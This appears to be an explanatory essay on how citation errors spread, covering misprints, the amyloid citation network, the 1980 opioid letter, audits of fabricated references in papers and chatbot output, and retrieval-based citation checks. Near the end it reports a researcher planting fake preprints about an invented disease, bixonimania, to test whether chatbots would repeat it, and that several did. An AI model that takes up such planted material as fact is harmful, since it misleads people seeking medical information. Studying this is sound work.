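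How well authors know a source depends on when they found it. In an earlier version of the study, *Status drives how we cite* (2020), the average rating was about one point lower for references authors found while drafting the manuscript than for those they knew before the project. Authors found about 58% of their references before the project or in its early stages. Later they relied more on database searches, and Teplitskiy and colleagues suggest that authors at that stage mostly want a reference for an argument they have already chosen.

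The team's results on famous papers have changed. *Why (almost) Everything We Know About Citations is Wrong*, an abstract with preliminary findings, reported that authors knew famous papers less well than obscure ones. Times Higher Education reported the same from an early survey of six fields, in which authors knew around 40% of the articles they had cited only "slightly well" or "not well". The 2022 paper found the opposite. Among references cited by the same author, a tenfold increase in citations went with a knowledge rating about 0.12 points higher. This evidence is stronger because it comes from more fields and accounts for differences between authors. The effect is small, but it suggests that authors did not read the celebrated papers in the misprint study less carefully than usual.

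### What carries over to machines

A retrieval-equipped model that fetches the volume, page and year from a database doesn't need to copy them from another paper's reference list, so this kind of misprint should largely disappear. Errors in the database would remain. In Stegmann's example, three sets of authors had correctly given the page number as 1181 but the database had 118, so a tool that trusted the database would have replaced the correct number with the wrong one.

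However, correct bibliographic details don't show that anyone opened the paper. The 2002 study defines a reader as someone who has at least consulted "a trusted source" for the reference, and it includes a heavily used database as one. By this definition, a model that looks up a paper's details counts as a reader even if it has never had access to the text.

The claim can still come from a source other than the paper cited. In the velorast example, a model might find the 2021 review, take the trial's result from it, look up Hartmann and Oyelaran in a database, and cite the trial. If the review misreports nine minutes as nineteen, the answer will give nineteen minutes with a correct reference to a paper that says nine. This is harder to detect than an ordinary secondary quotation, because the review does not appear in the reference. Human copiers sometimes repeated a wrong page number, which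 revealed the copying, but software that fills in the details removes that clue. If a retrieval system logs its searches, its operator has a better clue, because they can see from the log whether the system retrieved the review and never opened the trial.

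## How weak claims gained authority in amyloid research and opioid prescribing

An author who takes a claim from a secondary source also copies any mistakes in it. Pavlovic, Weissgerber and colleagues (2020), in *How accurate are citations of frequently cited papers in biomedical literature?*, worked with first authors to check 7,438 citations of 27 highly cited papers. In their two samples, 11% and 15% of the citing articles contained at least one inaccurate citation. About a fifth of the inaccurate citations seemed to repeat a mistake from an earlier paper. Most of the mistakes therefore seem to be new, but the copied ones can make a weak claim look well established. Two studies have each traced one claim through hundreds of papers, one in research on a muscle disease and the other in the debate about opioid painkillers.

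### A citation network for one claim

β amyloid is a protein that accumulates in the brain in Alzheimer's disease. Many researchers came to believe that it also damages muscle in sporadic inclusion body myositis, and that the patients' own muscle fibres produce it. Greenberg (2009), in *How citation distortions create unfounded authority*, did no experiments on whether this is true. He studied how authors used citations to support it.

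Greenberg searched PubMed, the US database of medical literature, and found 766 papers that might mention β amyloid or two related molecules in connection with muscle disease. Of these, 242 discussed the molecules in inclusion body myositis. He collected every statement about the claim, along with its citations. He sorted the papers into those with primary data (experimental results on patients' muscle), reviews of myositis, studies of animal or cell models, and everything else. He graded each citation by whether the sentence containing it supported the claim. A second investigator checked the extracted text and citations for 17% of the papers, including all those with primary data. By October 2007 the network contained 675 citations, of which 636 were supportive, 18 neutral and 21 critical.

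To find the most influential papers, Greenberg used a method that the computer scientist Jon Kleinberg developed for ranking web pages. Each paper gets an authority score, which is high if papers with high hub scores cite it, and a hub score, which is high if it cites papers with high authority scores. A computer repeats the calculation until the scores settle. The ten papers with the most authority all presented the claim as true. Only four of them contained primary data, and all four came from the same laboratory. Two of the four probably reported mostly the same data without citing each other.

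### Citation bias, amplification and invention

Greenberg defines citation bias as a statistically significant difference in how often authors cite papers with primary data. Four such papers supported the claim and received 94% of the 214 citations to primary data, about 50 each. Six others weakened or refuted it and received the remaining 6%, about two each.

The neglected data were not obviously worse. Three independent laboratories had studied 35 patients. They found no affected muscle fibres in 28 patients and five or fewer in each of the other seven, although a typical biopsy section contains thousands of fibres. The supportive papers had not reported how many fibres were affected. Two of the neglected papers came from the same laboratory as the four supportive ones, so authors seem to have avoided citing them because of their results rather than who wrote them. One of these two papers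 was never cited again by the laboratory, which cited other primary data on β amyloid 104 times.

Amplification is the growth of support for a claim through citations to papers that contain no data on it. Greenberg measured it by counting citation paths, the chains of citations that lead from one paper to another. Suppose a review cites four data papers and 50 later papers cite the review. Those 54 citations create 200 two-step paths from the later papers to the data papers. In the amyloid network Greenberg studied, 220,553 paths supported the claim and 28 were critical. Between 1996 and 2007, supportive citations grew sevenfold and supportive paths grew 777-fold.

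Paths multiply in any growing literature where authors cite reviews, so the 777-fold growth is less remarkable than it sounds. Better evidence is that 95% of all paths ran through four reviews by the same research group, compared with 8% for four randomly chosen papers.

Greenberg uses "invention" for several ways of creating an apparent fact through citation:

| Form | What the author does | Example from the network |
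|---|---|---|
| Citation diversion | Cites a paper but changes its meaning | Three papers cited a study as confirming the claim, although it had found no β amyloid in three of five patients. |
| Citation transmutation | Turns a hypothesis into a fact | Deposits that "may represent early changes" became deposits that precede other damage. |
| Dead-end citation | Cites a paper with nothing on the claim | This happened in 9 of 37 citations for the idea that β amyloid appears before other damage. |
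| Back-door invention | Cites an abstract as if it were a full paper | Seven papers did this, with 17 citations to 12 abstracts. |
| Title invention | Announces experimental results in a title without reporting any such experiment | Greenberg gives no count. |

Diversion, transmutation and dead-end citations are quotation errors, so a checker could find them by opening the source. Citation bias is harder to detect because every citation in a biased paper can be accurate, which would give the paper high citation precision.

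Greenberg also simulated what would happen without the bias. He amended every supportive statement to acknowledge the critical evidence available at the time, then recalculated the scores. Five of the six neglected papers became authorities. The ranking therefore depended strongly on what authors left out, but the simulation doesn't show what researchers would have believed if they had known about the neglected papers.

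The amyloid claim may be an extreme case. *Selective citation in scientific literature on the human health effects of bisphenol A*, a study of research on a chemical used in plastics, also found citation bias, but papers that reported harm were only 1.5 times as likely to be cited as other papers. Greenberg graded most of the statements alone, and other readers might have interpreted some of them differently.

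### Five sentences about hospital patients

In January 1980 the *New England Journal of Medicine* published "Addiction Rare in Patients Treated with Narcotics", a five-sentence letter by Jane Porter and Hershel Jick. They had examined the records of 39,946 hospital patients, of whom 11,882 had received at least one narcotic. They found four reasonably well documented cases of addiction among patients with no history of it, or about one for every 3,000 people who received the drugs. They concluded that addiction is rare "in medical patients with no history of addiction".

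The letter does not report how long patients took the drugs or what happened after they left hospital. A patient who received a single dose would have counted among the 11,882. The data therefore could not show how often people become addicted when they take opioids at home for months to treat chronic pain.

*A 1980 Letter on the Risk of Opioid Addiction* (Leung, Macdonald and colleagues, 2017) reported 608 citations of the letter up to March 2017. Eleven other letters that the same journal published around the same time had a median of 11 citations. Two reviewers independently judged how each citing article portrayed the 1980 letter. By their count, 439 articles (72.2%) used the letter to support the claim that patients who take opioids rarely become addicted, and 491 (80.8%) did not mention that the letter's patients were in hospital.

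Neither percentage is an error rate, because Porter and Jick did conclude that addiction was rare in the patients they studied, and an author who criticizes the letter might also leave out the hospital setting. But at least 439 + 491 − 608 = 322 articles, or 53%, must have both used the letter as evidence that addiction was rare and not mentioned that the patients were in hospital. CBS News quotes one author who went further, writing that pain patients with no history of abuse are "literally at no risk for addiction". The 2017 analysis mentions gross misrepresentations of this kind but gives no percentage for them.

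Citations of the letter rose sharply after the opioid OxyContin went on sale in 1995. Leung, Macdonald and colleagues believe that the citations contributed to the opioid crisis by reassuring doctors. Their data can't establish this, because citation counts don't show what doctors read or why they prescribed opioids. Marketing could also have increased both prescriptions and citations. In 2007 the manufacturer of OxyContin and three executives pleaded guilty to charges that they had misled regulators, doctors and patients about the risk of addiction.

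Later accounts of the letter contain new errors. Business Insider's *This one-paragraph letter may have launched the opioid epidemic* reprints it without the "no" in one sentence, so that the four addicted patients "had a history of addiction". Rutgers' *The Four-Sentence Letter Behind the Rise of Oxycontin* undercounts the letter's sentences by one and gives the number of addicted patients as two. Becker's Hospital Review, in *How a 101-word letter in an academic journal helped fuel the opioid epidemic*, gives the total number of patients as 11,822 instead of 11,882. The same wrong number appears in a Los Angeles Times story that the blog Muskegon Pundit (2017) copied, which suggests a common source, as with the misprints in physics references. Greenberg's study was also misreported. Ten days after it appeared, the academic publishing blog The Scholarly Kitchen (2009) described the belief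 as one about the muscles of Alzheimer's patients.

### From a limited finding to apparent agreement

Greenberg documents one short chain of citations from beginning to end. In a 1995 review, two researchers proposed as a hypothesis that the precursor of β amyloid accumulates early in the muscle disease. A second paper described this as likely and cited the review. A research group applying for a grant then stated the claim as fact, cited both papers, and used it to justify the proposed study. The second paper had relied on the review, so both of the application's citations led back to the same hypothesis.

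Longer citation chains can develop in the same way. Researchers report a finding that holds under certain conditions, and someone who cites it leaves out a condition, perhaps to fit the finding into one sentence of an introduction. Later authors repeat the shorter version. Some cite the intermediary, which lets a reader trace the change, but others cite only the original, so a reader can't tell where the condition was dropped.

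Liu, Xu and Huang (2026), in *Detecting Invisible Triangular Citations in Biomedical Research Using a Dual-Threshold Framework*, tried to detect these hidden intermediaries in research on a group of cancer drugs. They looked for pairs of papers that described the same source in similar words and shared at least ten references but did not cite each other. About 0.3% of the roughly 2.1 million pairs they compared met these criteria, and three experts confirmed 85 of a sample of 100. Almost all of the suspicious citations were in introductions and discussions, where authors summarize other people's work. But similar wording is only indirect evidence, since there are few ways to summarize one result in one sentence.

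Liu, Xu and Huang's introduction may itself contain a link in such a chain. In a 2023 BMJ article, Nicholas Peoples and colleagues wrote that up to 25% of all citations in the general scientific literature are inaccurate, which matches Smith and Cumberledge's figure for general science journals. Liu, Xu and Huang, apparently citing the BMJ article, write that up to 25% of the biomedical literature contains inaccurate citations. Their wording changes the figure from a share of citations to a share of the literature, and its scope from general science to biomedicine.

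A reader who counts papers will overestimate the evidence for a claim that has spread through repetition. Suppose a study's result is three times as likely if the claim is true as if it is false. Ten independent studies with this result multiply the odds in favour of the claim by 3¹⁰, or about 59,000. Ten papers that repeat a single study together multiply them by only 3. Discussion outgrew the evidence for "pseudoaddiction", the idea that some patients who seem addicted to opioids simply need more pain relief. *Pseudoaddiction* (Greene and Chambers, 2015) found 224 articles that discussed it by 2014. Only 18 contributed to the concept or questioned it, and none of those tested it empirically.

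### Whether retrieval would break the chain

The opioid letter should be an easy case for a retrieval-equipped model because both qualifications appear within five sentences. But the title doesn't mention that the patients were in hospital or that they had no history of addiction. A model that receives only the title and a short snippet could therefore produce the distorted version even after finding the right document. Abstracts can also leave out such conditions.

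The letter is also famous for being misquoted. The journal published an editor's note about it in 2017, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *The opioid epidemic may have started with a doctor's letter*. A search for the letter is now likely to turn up criticism, so in this case its fame makes the correction easier to find.

Popular corrections are not always right, though. Gwern's *Leprechaun Hunting & Citogenesis*, a collection of academic legends, traces the story that spinach owes its reputation for iron to a misplaced decimal point. A 1981 article used this story to debunk a myth, but a later researcher found no such error. Another researcher then found a decimal error in a figure for beans, which someone had apparently confused with spinach. A model that relied on the best-known correction would have repeated the decimal-point story.

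The amyloid claim is a harder test because checking its citations one by one would not expose the main problem. The model would have to find six rarely cited critical papers. If it read the five most cited of the ten papers with primary data, it would find all four supportive papers but only one of the six critical ones. If its search engine used Kleinberg's method, the top ten results would all endorse the claim. Following the references in a review would not help either, since Greenberg found that no review mentioned the critical data.

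Even a search that ignores popularity could miss the disagreement, because only 21 of the 675 citations in the network were critical. A system that retrieved ten of the citing passages at random would find no critical passage about 73% of the time.

But a search by meaning doesn't depend on citations, so it can find an uncited paper as easily as a famous one. If the model searched specifically for studies that had failed to find β amyloid in patients' muscle, the neglected papers might come first. Whether a model repeats a weak claim like this one therefore depends partly on whether it searches for evidence against the claim and on how many passages it reads.

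### How models choose and describe sources

Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Citing Less Critically*, compared the citations that models and people choose for the same place in a text. They took 1,746 papers from three 2025 conferences on language processing and removed one citing sentence at a time, 63,944 in all. They gave each model the sentences before and after the gap, the section heading, the paper's title, venue and year, and the number of works cited in the missing sentence. They asked it to name that many real papers and write a replacement sentence. The conference papers appeared after the models' training data ended, so the models couldn't have memorized the missing sentences.

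A judge model labelled each sentence as supporting, contrasting or merely mentioning the cited work. "Contrasting" covers disagreement and competing methods that the authors claim to improve on. Human authors wrote 19% of their sentences as contrasting, compared with 11% to 17% for the six models. Five of the six models also had a higher share of supporting sentences than the human authors' 21%, and GPT-5.1 had the highest, at 41%.

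The models often turned criticism into support. They replaced 12.5% to 31.1% of contrasting human sentences with supporting ones, depending on the model. The opposite change happened in only 3.6% to 7.6% of cases. In one example, the human sentence cited a study to show that language models fail at a practical form of theory of mind, the ability to reason about what others think. GPT-5.1 cited a different study and wrote that language models can show such abilities.

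In supporting sentences, the models also chose papers with 1.3 to 4.5 times as many citations as the ones people chose. The gap was much smaller in contrasting sentences, and two models chose less-cited papers than people did. But the papers the models chose for contrast were 1.6 to 3.3 years older than the ones people chose. In a literature like the one on β amyloid, favoring highly cited papers to support a claim would lead a model to the same four data papers and the same reviews.

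Self-citation helped to spread the amyloid claim. People cited themselves or a direct co-author in 7% to 10% of cases, while the models cited the paper's authors or their co-authors in at most 1.6%. Models might therefore weaken such a chain of citations, unless the self-citing group's reviews are also the most popular ones.

Retrieval did not make the tone more critical. Liu, Chen and colleagues gave GPT-5.1 live web search for 599 sentences, a third of which were contrasting in the original. It wrote contrasting sentences in 10.2% of cases with search and 10.9% without. The gap between the model and the human authors is probably smaller than these figures suggest, because the judge model labeled fewer of GPT-5.1's sentences as contrasting than people did. In a separate sample of 77 sentences, the judge labeled 27% of the originals and 9% of GPT-5.1's versions as contrasting, while a majority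 of three human annotators labeled 26% and 18%. The search test measured only tone, so it doesn't show whether retrieval reduces the preference for famous papers.

Unlike in ordinary writing, the models had to guess what someone else wanted to say. A favourable sentence about a different paper is not a quotation error, and nobody checked whether the new sentences matched the papers they cited. The results are therefore evidence that the models tend to choose popular sources and describe them favourably, but not that they tend to misstate them. The six models, which include Claude 3.5 Haiku and Gemini 2.0 Flash, are also older than those most people use now.

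None of these studies gave a model both an original paper and later papers that misstate it, then recorded which version the model repeated. Such an experiment could pair a trial in hospital patients with zero to ten later papers that omit the hospital setting. If the model omits the setting more often as the number of later papers grows, it is treating repetition as evidence. Running the test with full texts and again with abstracts would show how much of the problem comes from giving the model only abstracts. The papers should be obscure, because models' training data probably includes accounts of how Porter and Jick was misquoted.

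## References to papers that do not exist

Repeated citation can also make a nonexistent paper look real. Tay describes an education paper, supposedly by Williamson and Piattoeva, that had 43 citations in Google Scholar. Both researchers have published on similar topics, but they didn't write this paper. Some of the citing papers are dated 2019 and 2021, before ChatGPT came out in late 2022, so people may have created the reference without AI, perhaps by merging two real papers. Tay is cautious about this because the citing papers come from very poor sources and their dates may be wrong.

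When Tay asked the free version of ChatGPT to find the paper, it searched the web and replied that the paper existed, based on a page from another journal that cited it. The paid version sometimes found a social media post by the supposed authors and identified the paper as fake, but its answer changed with the wording of the question.

### How a reference becomes a record

A citation index such as Google Scholar collects papers, extracts their references, tries to match each reference to a work in its database, and counts the matches. Matching often fails for innocent reasons, such as the cited work existing only in print or the citing author mistyping a name.

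Some indexes ignore a reference they can't match, but Google Scholar often creates a record from it, with the word "citation" in front of the title. The record has no abstract and usually no link to a text, but it collects citations like any other. Tay suspects that several papers must cite a work before Google Scholar does this. If so, a non-existent paper gets a record only after references to it have already spread. Library software may also link a non-existent reference to what looks like a catalogue entry, with an option to order a copy.

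OpenAlex and Semantic Scholar, two open indexes that many AI search tools rely on, apparently don't create records for papers that don't exist. But they can mistakenly match a reference to a non-existent paper with a real one that has a similar title. The real paper then gains a citation it didn't earn, and the reference appears to be valid.

### Two audits of published papers

Maxim Topaz, a health researcher at Columbia University, started counting non-existent references after a journal editor found one in his own manuscript. He told the journalist 林 (2026), in *AI催生生物医学科研危机？*, that he had polished the manuscript, a commentary, with a chatbot but had checked every reference.

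*Fabricated citations*, a letter to *The Lancet* by Topaz, Roguin and Gupta (2026), covers 2,471,758 open-access biomedical papers from January 2023 to February 2026. Of their 125.6 million references, 97.1 million carried a PubMed identifier, the number PubMed assigns to each paper it lists. Software compared the details in each of these references with the paper listed under its identifier. Filters and a language model then excluded mismatches caused by formatting problems or shortened titles. The software searched for the remaining titles in PubMed, OpenAlex, Google Scholar and Crossref, a large registry of DOIs. A reference counted as fabricated if none of the four had it.

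The team found 4,046 fabricated references in 2,810 papers. In 2023, about one paper in 2,828 contained a fabricated reference. The rate rose to one in 458 in 2025 and one in 277 in the first seven weeks of 2026. Three reviewers checked a sample of 500 entries and put the system's precision at 91%, so roughly 360 of the 4,046 may be false alarms. Nobody measured how many fabricated references the system missed. Retraction Watch's news report *One in 277 PubMed-indexed papers in 2026 shows fabricated references, says analysis* gives the total as 4,406, with two digits swapped.

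*LLM hallucinations in the wild* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) examined 111 million references in about 2.5 million papers. Most of the papers were preprints, which authors post before peer review, from arXiv, bioRxiv and SSRN. The rest were a 10% sample of recent papers from PubMed Central, the archive that Topaz and colleagues also used. Software searched for each cited title in Semantic Scholar and OpenAlex and found 95.1% of them. After a language model removed non-academic sources and repaired badly extracted titles, 1.54% were still unmatched. A Google Scholar search resolved some of those.

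Zhao and colleagues did not try to decide which of the remaining references were invented. Some references had always failed to match, and the rate of such failures was fairly stable until late 2022. They took that rate as a baseline and counted only the excess above it. If *u* is the unmatched rate in a given month, *b* the baseline and *n* the number of references, then

invented references ≈ (*u* − *b*) × *n*

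By August 2025 the excess was 0.21% of references on bioRxiv, 0.27% in PubMed Central, 0.39% on arXiv and 1.91% on SSRN, which hosts mainly social science and law. That is about 12,700 invented references in one month. The team's estimate of 146,932 for all of 2025 assumes the trend continued until December. Almost two thirds of the August total comes from PubMed Central, where the researchers must have extrapolated from a tenth of the papers.

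Both audits would probably have accepted the education paper that Tay describes. Topaz and colleagues searched Google Scholar, which lists it, and Zhao and colleagues counted a title as real if several papers on Google Scholar cited it. Zhao and colleagues also found that Google Scholar entries with no real publication behind them have multiplied since 2024, so this problem is growing.

### Why the counts differ

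The two totals cover different papers and periods, but the audits' rates differ even for PubMed Central. In late 2025, Topaz and colleagues found 51.3 fabricated references per 10,000 papers there, or one in 7,700 references, given about 39 checked references per paper. Zhao and colleagues measured an excess of one in 370 in August 2025, about twenty times as high.

Most of this gap probably comes from the PubMed identifiers. A paper that does not exist has no identifier, so any identifier on an invented reference belongs to a different paper. A commenter on the Retraction Watch article suggests that publishers' matching software attaches many of these identifiers. If the software finds nothing similar enough, the invented reference gets no identifier and falls into the 23% that Topaz and colleagues excluded. The same commenter found a materials science paper outside PubMed with nine apparently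 invented references, including one attributed to "J. Doe" and "J. Smith".

The estimate by Zhao and colleagues could also be too high, because it counts as invented any references that became harder to match after 2022 for other reasons. For instance, Naddaf and Quill (2026) note in *The growing problem of hallucinated citations*, a feature in *Nature*, that some authors ask a model to format their reference list and don't notice that it has rephrased the titles. These references may fail to match even though their sources are real.

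Two other audits relied on people to check the suspicious cases. Naddaf and Quill did one with Grounded AI, which sells reference-checking software. The other, *GhostCite*, covers eight conferences on AI and computer security.

| Audit | Publications | Test | Share affected in 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Topaz and colleagues | Open-access biomedical papers | The identifier leads to another paper, and four databases lack the title | 0.2% |
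| Naddaf and Quill | About 4,000 from five large publishers | Hand check of the 100 most suspicious | At least 1.6% |
| *GhostCite* | 14,607 conference papers | Hand check of every title without a close match | 1.6%, including real papers with a wrong title |

Naddaf and Quill estimate from their sample that more than 110,000 publications in 2025 were affected. In the *GhostCite* data, which also cover the years before ChatGPT, the share of affected papers stayed between 0.76% and 0.98% from 2020 to 2024. For example, a 2022 security paper cited "Heimdallr", supposedly from a 2021 conference, but the researchers checked the conference's complete proceedings and found no such paper. People therefore produced untraceable references at a noticeable rate without much help from AI, though some of these may be internal documents that outsiders can't find.

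### What the audits show about authors' tools

Neither of the two large audits recorded which tools the papers' authors had used. Fabricated references can come from careless use of AI, from deliberate misconduct, or from paper mills, which sell authorship of ready-made papers. According to Practical Neurology, Topaz and colleagues acknowledge that their analysis could not determine the cause.

Zhao and colleagues have some evidence that AI is involved. They estimated language model use from the wording of arXiv abstracts and found more invented references in subfields with more AI-assisted writing (a correlation of 0.44) and in papers with stronger signs of AI use. But we can't tell from an abstract's wording whether a reference came from a model's memory, a web search or another paper's bibliography.

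The timing is ambiguous too. Both teams found that the sharpest rise began in mid-2024, about 18 months after the release of ChatGPT. Topaz points out that biomedical papers take 100 to 200 days to appear, but that explains less than half of the delay, and preprints don't have to wait for a journal. Zhao and colleagues suggest that the rise may reflect newer products that search the web and compile references automatically. If they are right, retrieval-equipped models contributed to the problem. But more authors may also have been using models without search, so the total could have risen even while each new model invented fewer references.

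The data in these audits end in August 2025 and February 2026, so they can't settle whether hallucinated references "may be a thing of the past", as a headline in Retraction Watch's *Weekend reads* (2026) suggested in late November.

### A design that prevents invented references

Tay describes in four steps how a retrieval system can keep the model from writing any part of a reference except a label. For the velorast trial, they would look like this:

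1. The database gives every passage an identifier. The passage with the trial's result reaches the model with the label XQ47.
2. The model writes "Velorast shortened the time to fall asleep by nine minutes" and adds only XQ47.
3. Ordinary code checks that XQ47 is among the passages the search returned. If the model had written XQ74 by mistake, the code would find no such passage and could reject the citation.
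4. The code replaces XQ47 with the authors, title and journal stored in the database.

Tay cites a 2023 thesis which found that even early academic search tools, such as Elicit, SciSpace and Scopus AI, did not fabricate references.

This protection depends on the database being accurate. If it contained records of papers that do not exist, as Google Scholar's does, the code would insert perfectly formatted references to them. The method also suits a fixed collection of papers better than the open web, where nobody has checked in advance that the works a page mentions are real. In Tay's test, the journal page that ChatGPT found was real, so a check of its address would have succeeded.

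### How often retrieval tools still invent references and links

In *Comparative evaluation of artificial intelligence–assisted literature search tools* (Di Febo, Jeanneret Medina and colleagues, 2026), cardiologists tested the free versions of ChatGPT-5, Elicit, Consensus and Scite, all with live retrieval, alongside PubMed searches. They asked about four topics in treating heart failure with pacemakers, requested up to ten references at a time, and checked every reference by hand. None of the 670 references in the main comparison was invented, though some had small errors in the title, DOI or authors.

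The team then asked ChatGPT-5 to list as many clinical studies on each topic as a published systematic review had included, which ranged from 11 to 22. Ten of the 59 references (17%) did not exist, and all ten were among the 15 references that came after 11th place in their lists. Nine of the ten were in the longest list, which covered a broad and fairly new topic.

Di Febo and colleagues suggest that a model starts to fabricate when a user asks for more references than there are suitable studies. But the human reviewers had found 22 suitable studies on that topic, so enough real ones existed. It seems more likely that ChatGPT ran out of studies it had found and filled the remaining places from parametric memory. The team submitted each prompt only once, so another run might produce a different number. Still, the result suggests that asking for a fixed number of references is risky even when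 the model can search.

*GhostCite* seems to contradict the good result for short lists. It asked 13 models for 10, 20 or 30 computer science references at a time, and 14% to 95% were invalid, depending on the model. Turning on web search made no consistent difference. However, it used a third-party service whose search setting may not have activated the vendors' full search tools, so the result is weak evidence about retrieval.

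Models can also invent links. Rao, Wong and Callison-Burch (2026), in *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents*, tested about 23,000 links from ten commercial systems with web search. When a link failed, they looked for the address in the Wayback Machine, an archive of old web pages. They called the link stale if the archive had a copy and hallucinated if it had none.

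The share of hallucinated links ranged from 3.0% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet to 13.3% for the deep research version of Gemini 2.5 Pro. Together, the two deep research agents had a rate of 10.7%, compared with 4.8% for the eight ordinary models with search. Gemini's agent, which cited 113 links per question, accounts for most of the difference. OpenAI's agent had a rate of only 3.5%, so these results don't show that deep research causes models to invent links.

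Rao and colleagues regard these rates as lower bounds, but the rates could also be too high, because a page that the archive never saved counts as hallucinated once it disappears. A model can also name a real paper and get its address wrong, so a bad link does not show that the paper doesn't exist. Most of the ten systems date from 2024 or early 2025. On a second set of questions, newer models still gave links that did not open: 4.2% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 8.5% for GPT-5.1 and 9.4% for Claude Sonnet 4.5.

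Broken links are comparatively easy to fix. The team gave these three models a small program, urlhealth, that tests a link and checks the archive, and let them revise their answers to 435 questions. The share of links that did not open fell from 16.0% to 0.6% for GPT-5.1, from 6.1% to 0.1% for Gemini and from 4.9% to 0.8% for Claude. A smaller model, GPT-5 nano, also ran the checks but kept proposing links that had already failed. The program could not classify 10% to 20% of the links, often because a website blocked it, but most of the unclassified links in a sample worked.

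The test measured only whether links open, so a model could pass it by replacing a dead link with any working page, even one unrelated to the claim. Rao and colleagues propose that systems should print only links to pages they have visited, which would prevent invented addresses.

### Existence checks and false alarms

A program can check a reference by searching registries such as Crossref for its title and measuring how similar the closest result is. The *GhostCite* software accepts a similarity of more than 0.9 out of 1, which allows for a difference of one or two words in a long title. Of the 2.2 million references in its conference papers, it flagged 2,530 that did not meet this threshold. Sixteen research assistants spent about a month checking them:

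- 1,301 (51%) were valid references that the software had failed to match.
- 490 (19%) were websites and other non-academic sources.
- 603 (24%) were untraceable.
- 136 (5%) were real papers with serious errors in their details.

Most of the flags were therefore false alarms, even though the software flagged only about one reference in 870, because invented references are rare. Suppose 100 of 40,000 references are invented and a checker is right 90% of the time about both kinds. It would catch 90 invented references and wrongly flag 3,990 real ones, so about 98% of its flags would be wrong. Rao and colleagues report that a checking system called CiteAudit reached 97% accuracy on artificial test cases but 90% on real ones. An accuracy of 90% might be enough for an author who rechecks the flagged references in one paper, but an automatic rejection system would need to be far more accurate.

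False alarms are also more likely for authors who cite regional journals in languages other than English. Naddaf and Quill confirmed a non-existent reference in 65 of their 100 most suspicious publications, while 22 turned out to be fine. They could not decide about the other 13, some of which cited such journals.

Asking a language model whether a reference is real is not a good substitute for searching a registry. *GhostCite* tested 13 models on 100 references, half of them valid, with web search switched on through the same third-party service. On average, the models classified 38% correctly, which is worse than guessing.

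Existence checks can also flag a real paper as non-existent because it is badly cited. Sixteen of the conference papers examined in *GhostCite* cite a real image-recognition study under a title it never had. *GhostCite* traces the error to the "cite" button on OpenReview, a website that hosts conference papers and their reviews. The button may have supplied the wrong title, so an author who relied on it could look as careless as one who relied on a chatbot.

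Many journals now screen references. The editor of a political science journal told Naddaf and Quill that she rejected a quarter of about 100 submissions in January 2026 because of fake references. Grounded AI's chief executive says its software flags about ten times as many problematic references in submissions as in published work, which suggests that publishers stop a large share. Zhao and colleagues seem to have found the opposite. They compared 2,241 bioRxiv preprints that had unmatched references with the published versions, and 85.3% of the invented references were still there. But they could study only papers that journals had accepted. Both results would make sense if journals reject many of the worst manuscripts but rarely correct the reference lists of those they accept.

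### Sanctions

In May 2026 Thomas Dietterich, who chairs arXiv's computer science section, announced a one-year ban for authors who submit unchecked output from a language model. Research Information quotes his reminder that every author takes full responsibility for a paper's contents, however they were produced. The ban requires "incontrovertible evidence", such as hallucinated references or a leftover comment from the model. arXiv's scientific director, Steinn Sigurðsson, told CERN Courier (2026) that the ban enforces existing rules. After the year, some authors may post only work that has passed peer review elsewhere, typically until they have submitted three such papers. arXiv holds every co-author who agreed to the submission responsible, but for collaborations with thousands of members it leaves the main sanction to the collaboration.

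Dietterich argues that after such evidence "we can't trust anything in the paper". That is plausible for the cancer surgery paper in the Topaz audit, where 18 of 30 checked references were fabricated, but less convincing for the typical case, since 91% of the affected papers had only one or two fabricated references. Topaz considers many of these honest mistakes and would correct the paper unless its conclusions depend on the missing source. In a commentary on the audit, two former editors of medical journals call for retracting any paper with a hallucinated reference. At the time of the audit, publishers had neither corrected nor retracted more than 98% of the affected papers.

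The Times Higher Education headline *Ban for authors submitting AI content ‘welcome but unenforceable’* sums up one reaction to arXiv's policy. The ban will deter authors only if they expect arXiv to notice violations. Zhao and colleagues estimate that 78.8% of the non-existent references submitted to arXiv in the years before the announcement got past its moderators.

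## An invented disease and retracted studies in chatbot answers

A source can exist, match its reference, contain the claim a model cites it for, and still be worthless. This was true of two preprints from spring 2024 about bixonimania, a condition that supposedly darkens the eyelids of people who spend too long looking at screens. Almira Osmanovic Thunström, who does medical research at Sweden's University of Gothenburg, had invented the disease with her team to test whether chatbots would repeat it.

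### From a blog post to a medical journal

In Scientific American's *This researcher made up a disease to test AI. It failed miserably*, Osmanovic Thunström explains that few of her students knew where language models get their data. She wanted a case they could follow from beginning to end. Her team published the first of two blog posts on Medium on 16 March 2024, a preprint on 26 April and a second preprint on 6 May.

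Anyone who read the preprints could have seen that they were a joke. At least one contains the sentence "This entire paper is made up". The lead author's name, Lazljiv Izgubljenovic, roughly means "lying loser", and neither his university nor its city exists. The acknowledgements thank colleagues on the Starship Enterprise, and the listed funders include a Sideshow Bob foundation, named after a villain from *The Simpsons*.

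Smithsonian magazine's *Scientists Invented a Disease to Test Whether A.I. Knew It Was Fake* repeats several chatbot answers from a report in *Nature*. In April 2024 Microsoft's Copilot called bixonimania "an intriguing and relatively rare condition". Google's Gemini attributed it to "excessive exposure to blue light", and ChatGPT told users whether their symptoms might mean they had it. Some questions named the disease, while others mentioned only discoloured eyelids and blue light. When Osmanovic Thunström described symptoms, the chatbots suggested bixonimania only after she had ruled out conditions such as conjunctivitis and mentioned spending a lot of time in front of a screen.

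In November 2024 the peer-reviewed journal *Cureus* published *Clinical and Dermoscopic Evaluation of Periorbital Melanosis and Its Psychological Impact*, in which Banchhor, Gupta and Mahendra (2024) reported on 250 patients with dark circles around the eyes. They described bixonimania as "an emerging form" of this condition "linked to blue light exposure" and cited the second preprint, whose title ends with "An RCT with an r-BS design". The invented disease fitted their results, because patients with more severe dark circles had reported more screen time.

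*Cureus* retracted the paper on 30 March 2026, after *Nature* asked about it. Tangermann's *Researchers Invented a Fake Disease to Trick AI* quotes the retraction notice, which mentions "three irrelevant references, including one reference to a fictitious disease". That same month, ChatGPT told *Nature* that bixonimania was "probably a made-up, fringe, or pseudoscientific label", then a few days later described it as real. An OpenAI spokesperson replied that the technology had become "better at providing safe, accurate medical information". Tangermann also lists Perplexity's search engine among the systems that accepted the disease as real, but gives no date.

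### Training, search or a leading question

The April 2024 answers could have come about in three ways. A model could have learned about bixonimania in training, found it through a web search, or answered a question as if the disease were real even though it appeared nowhere in the model's data.

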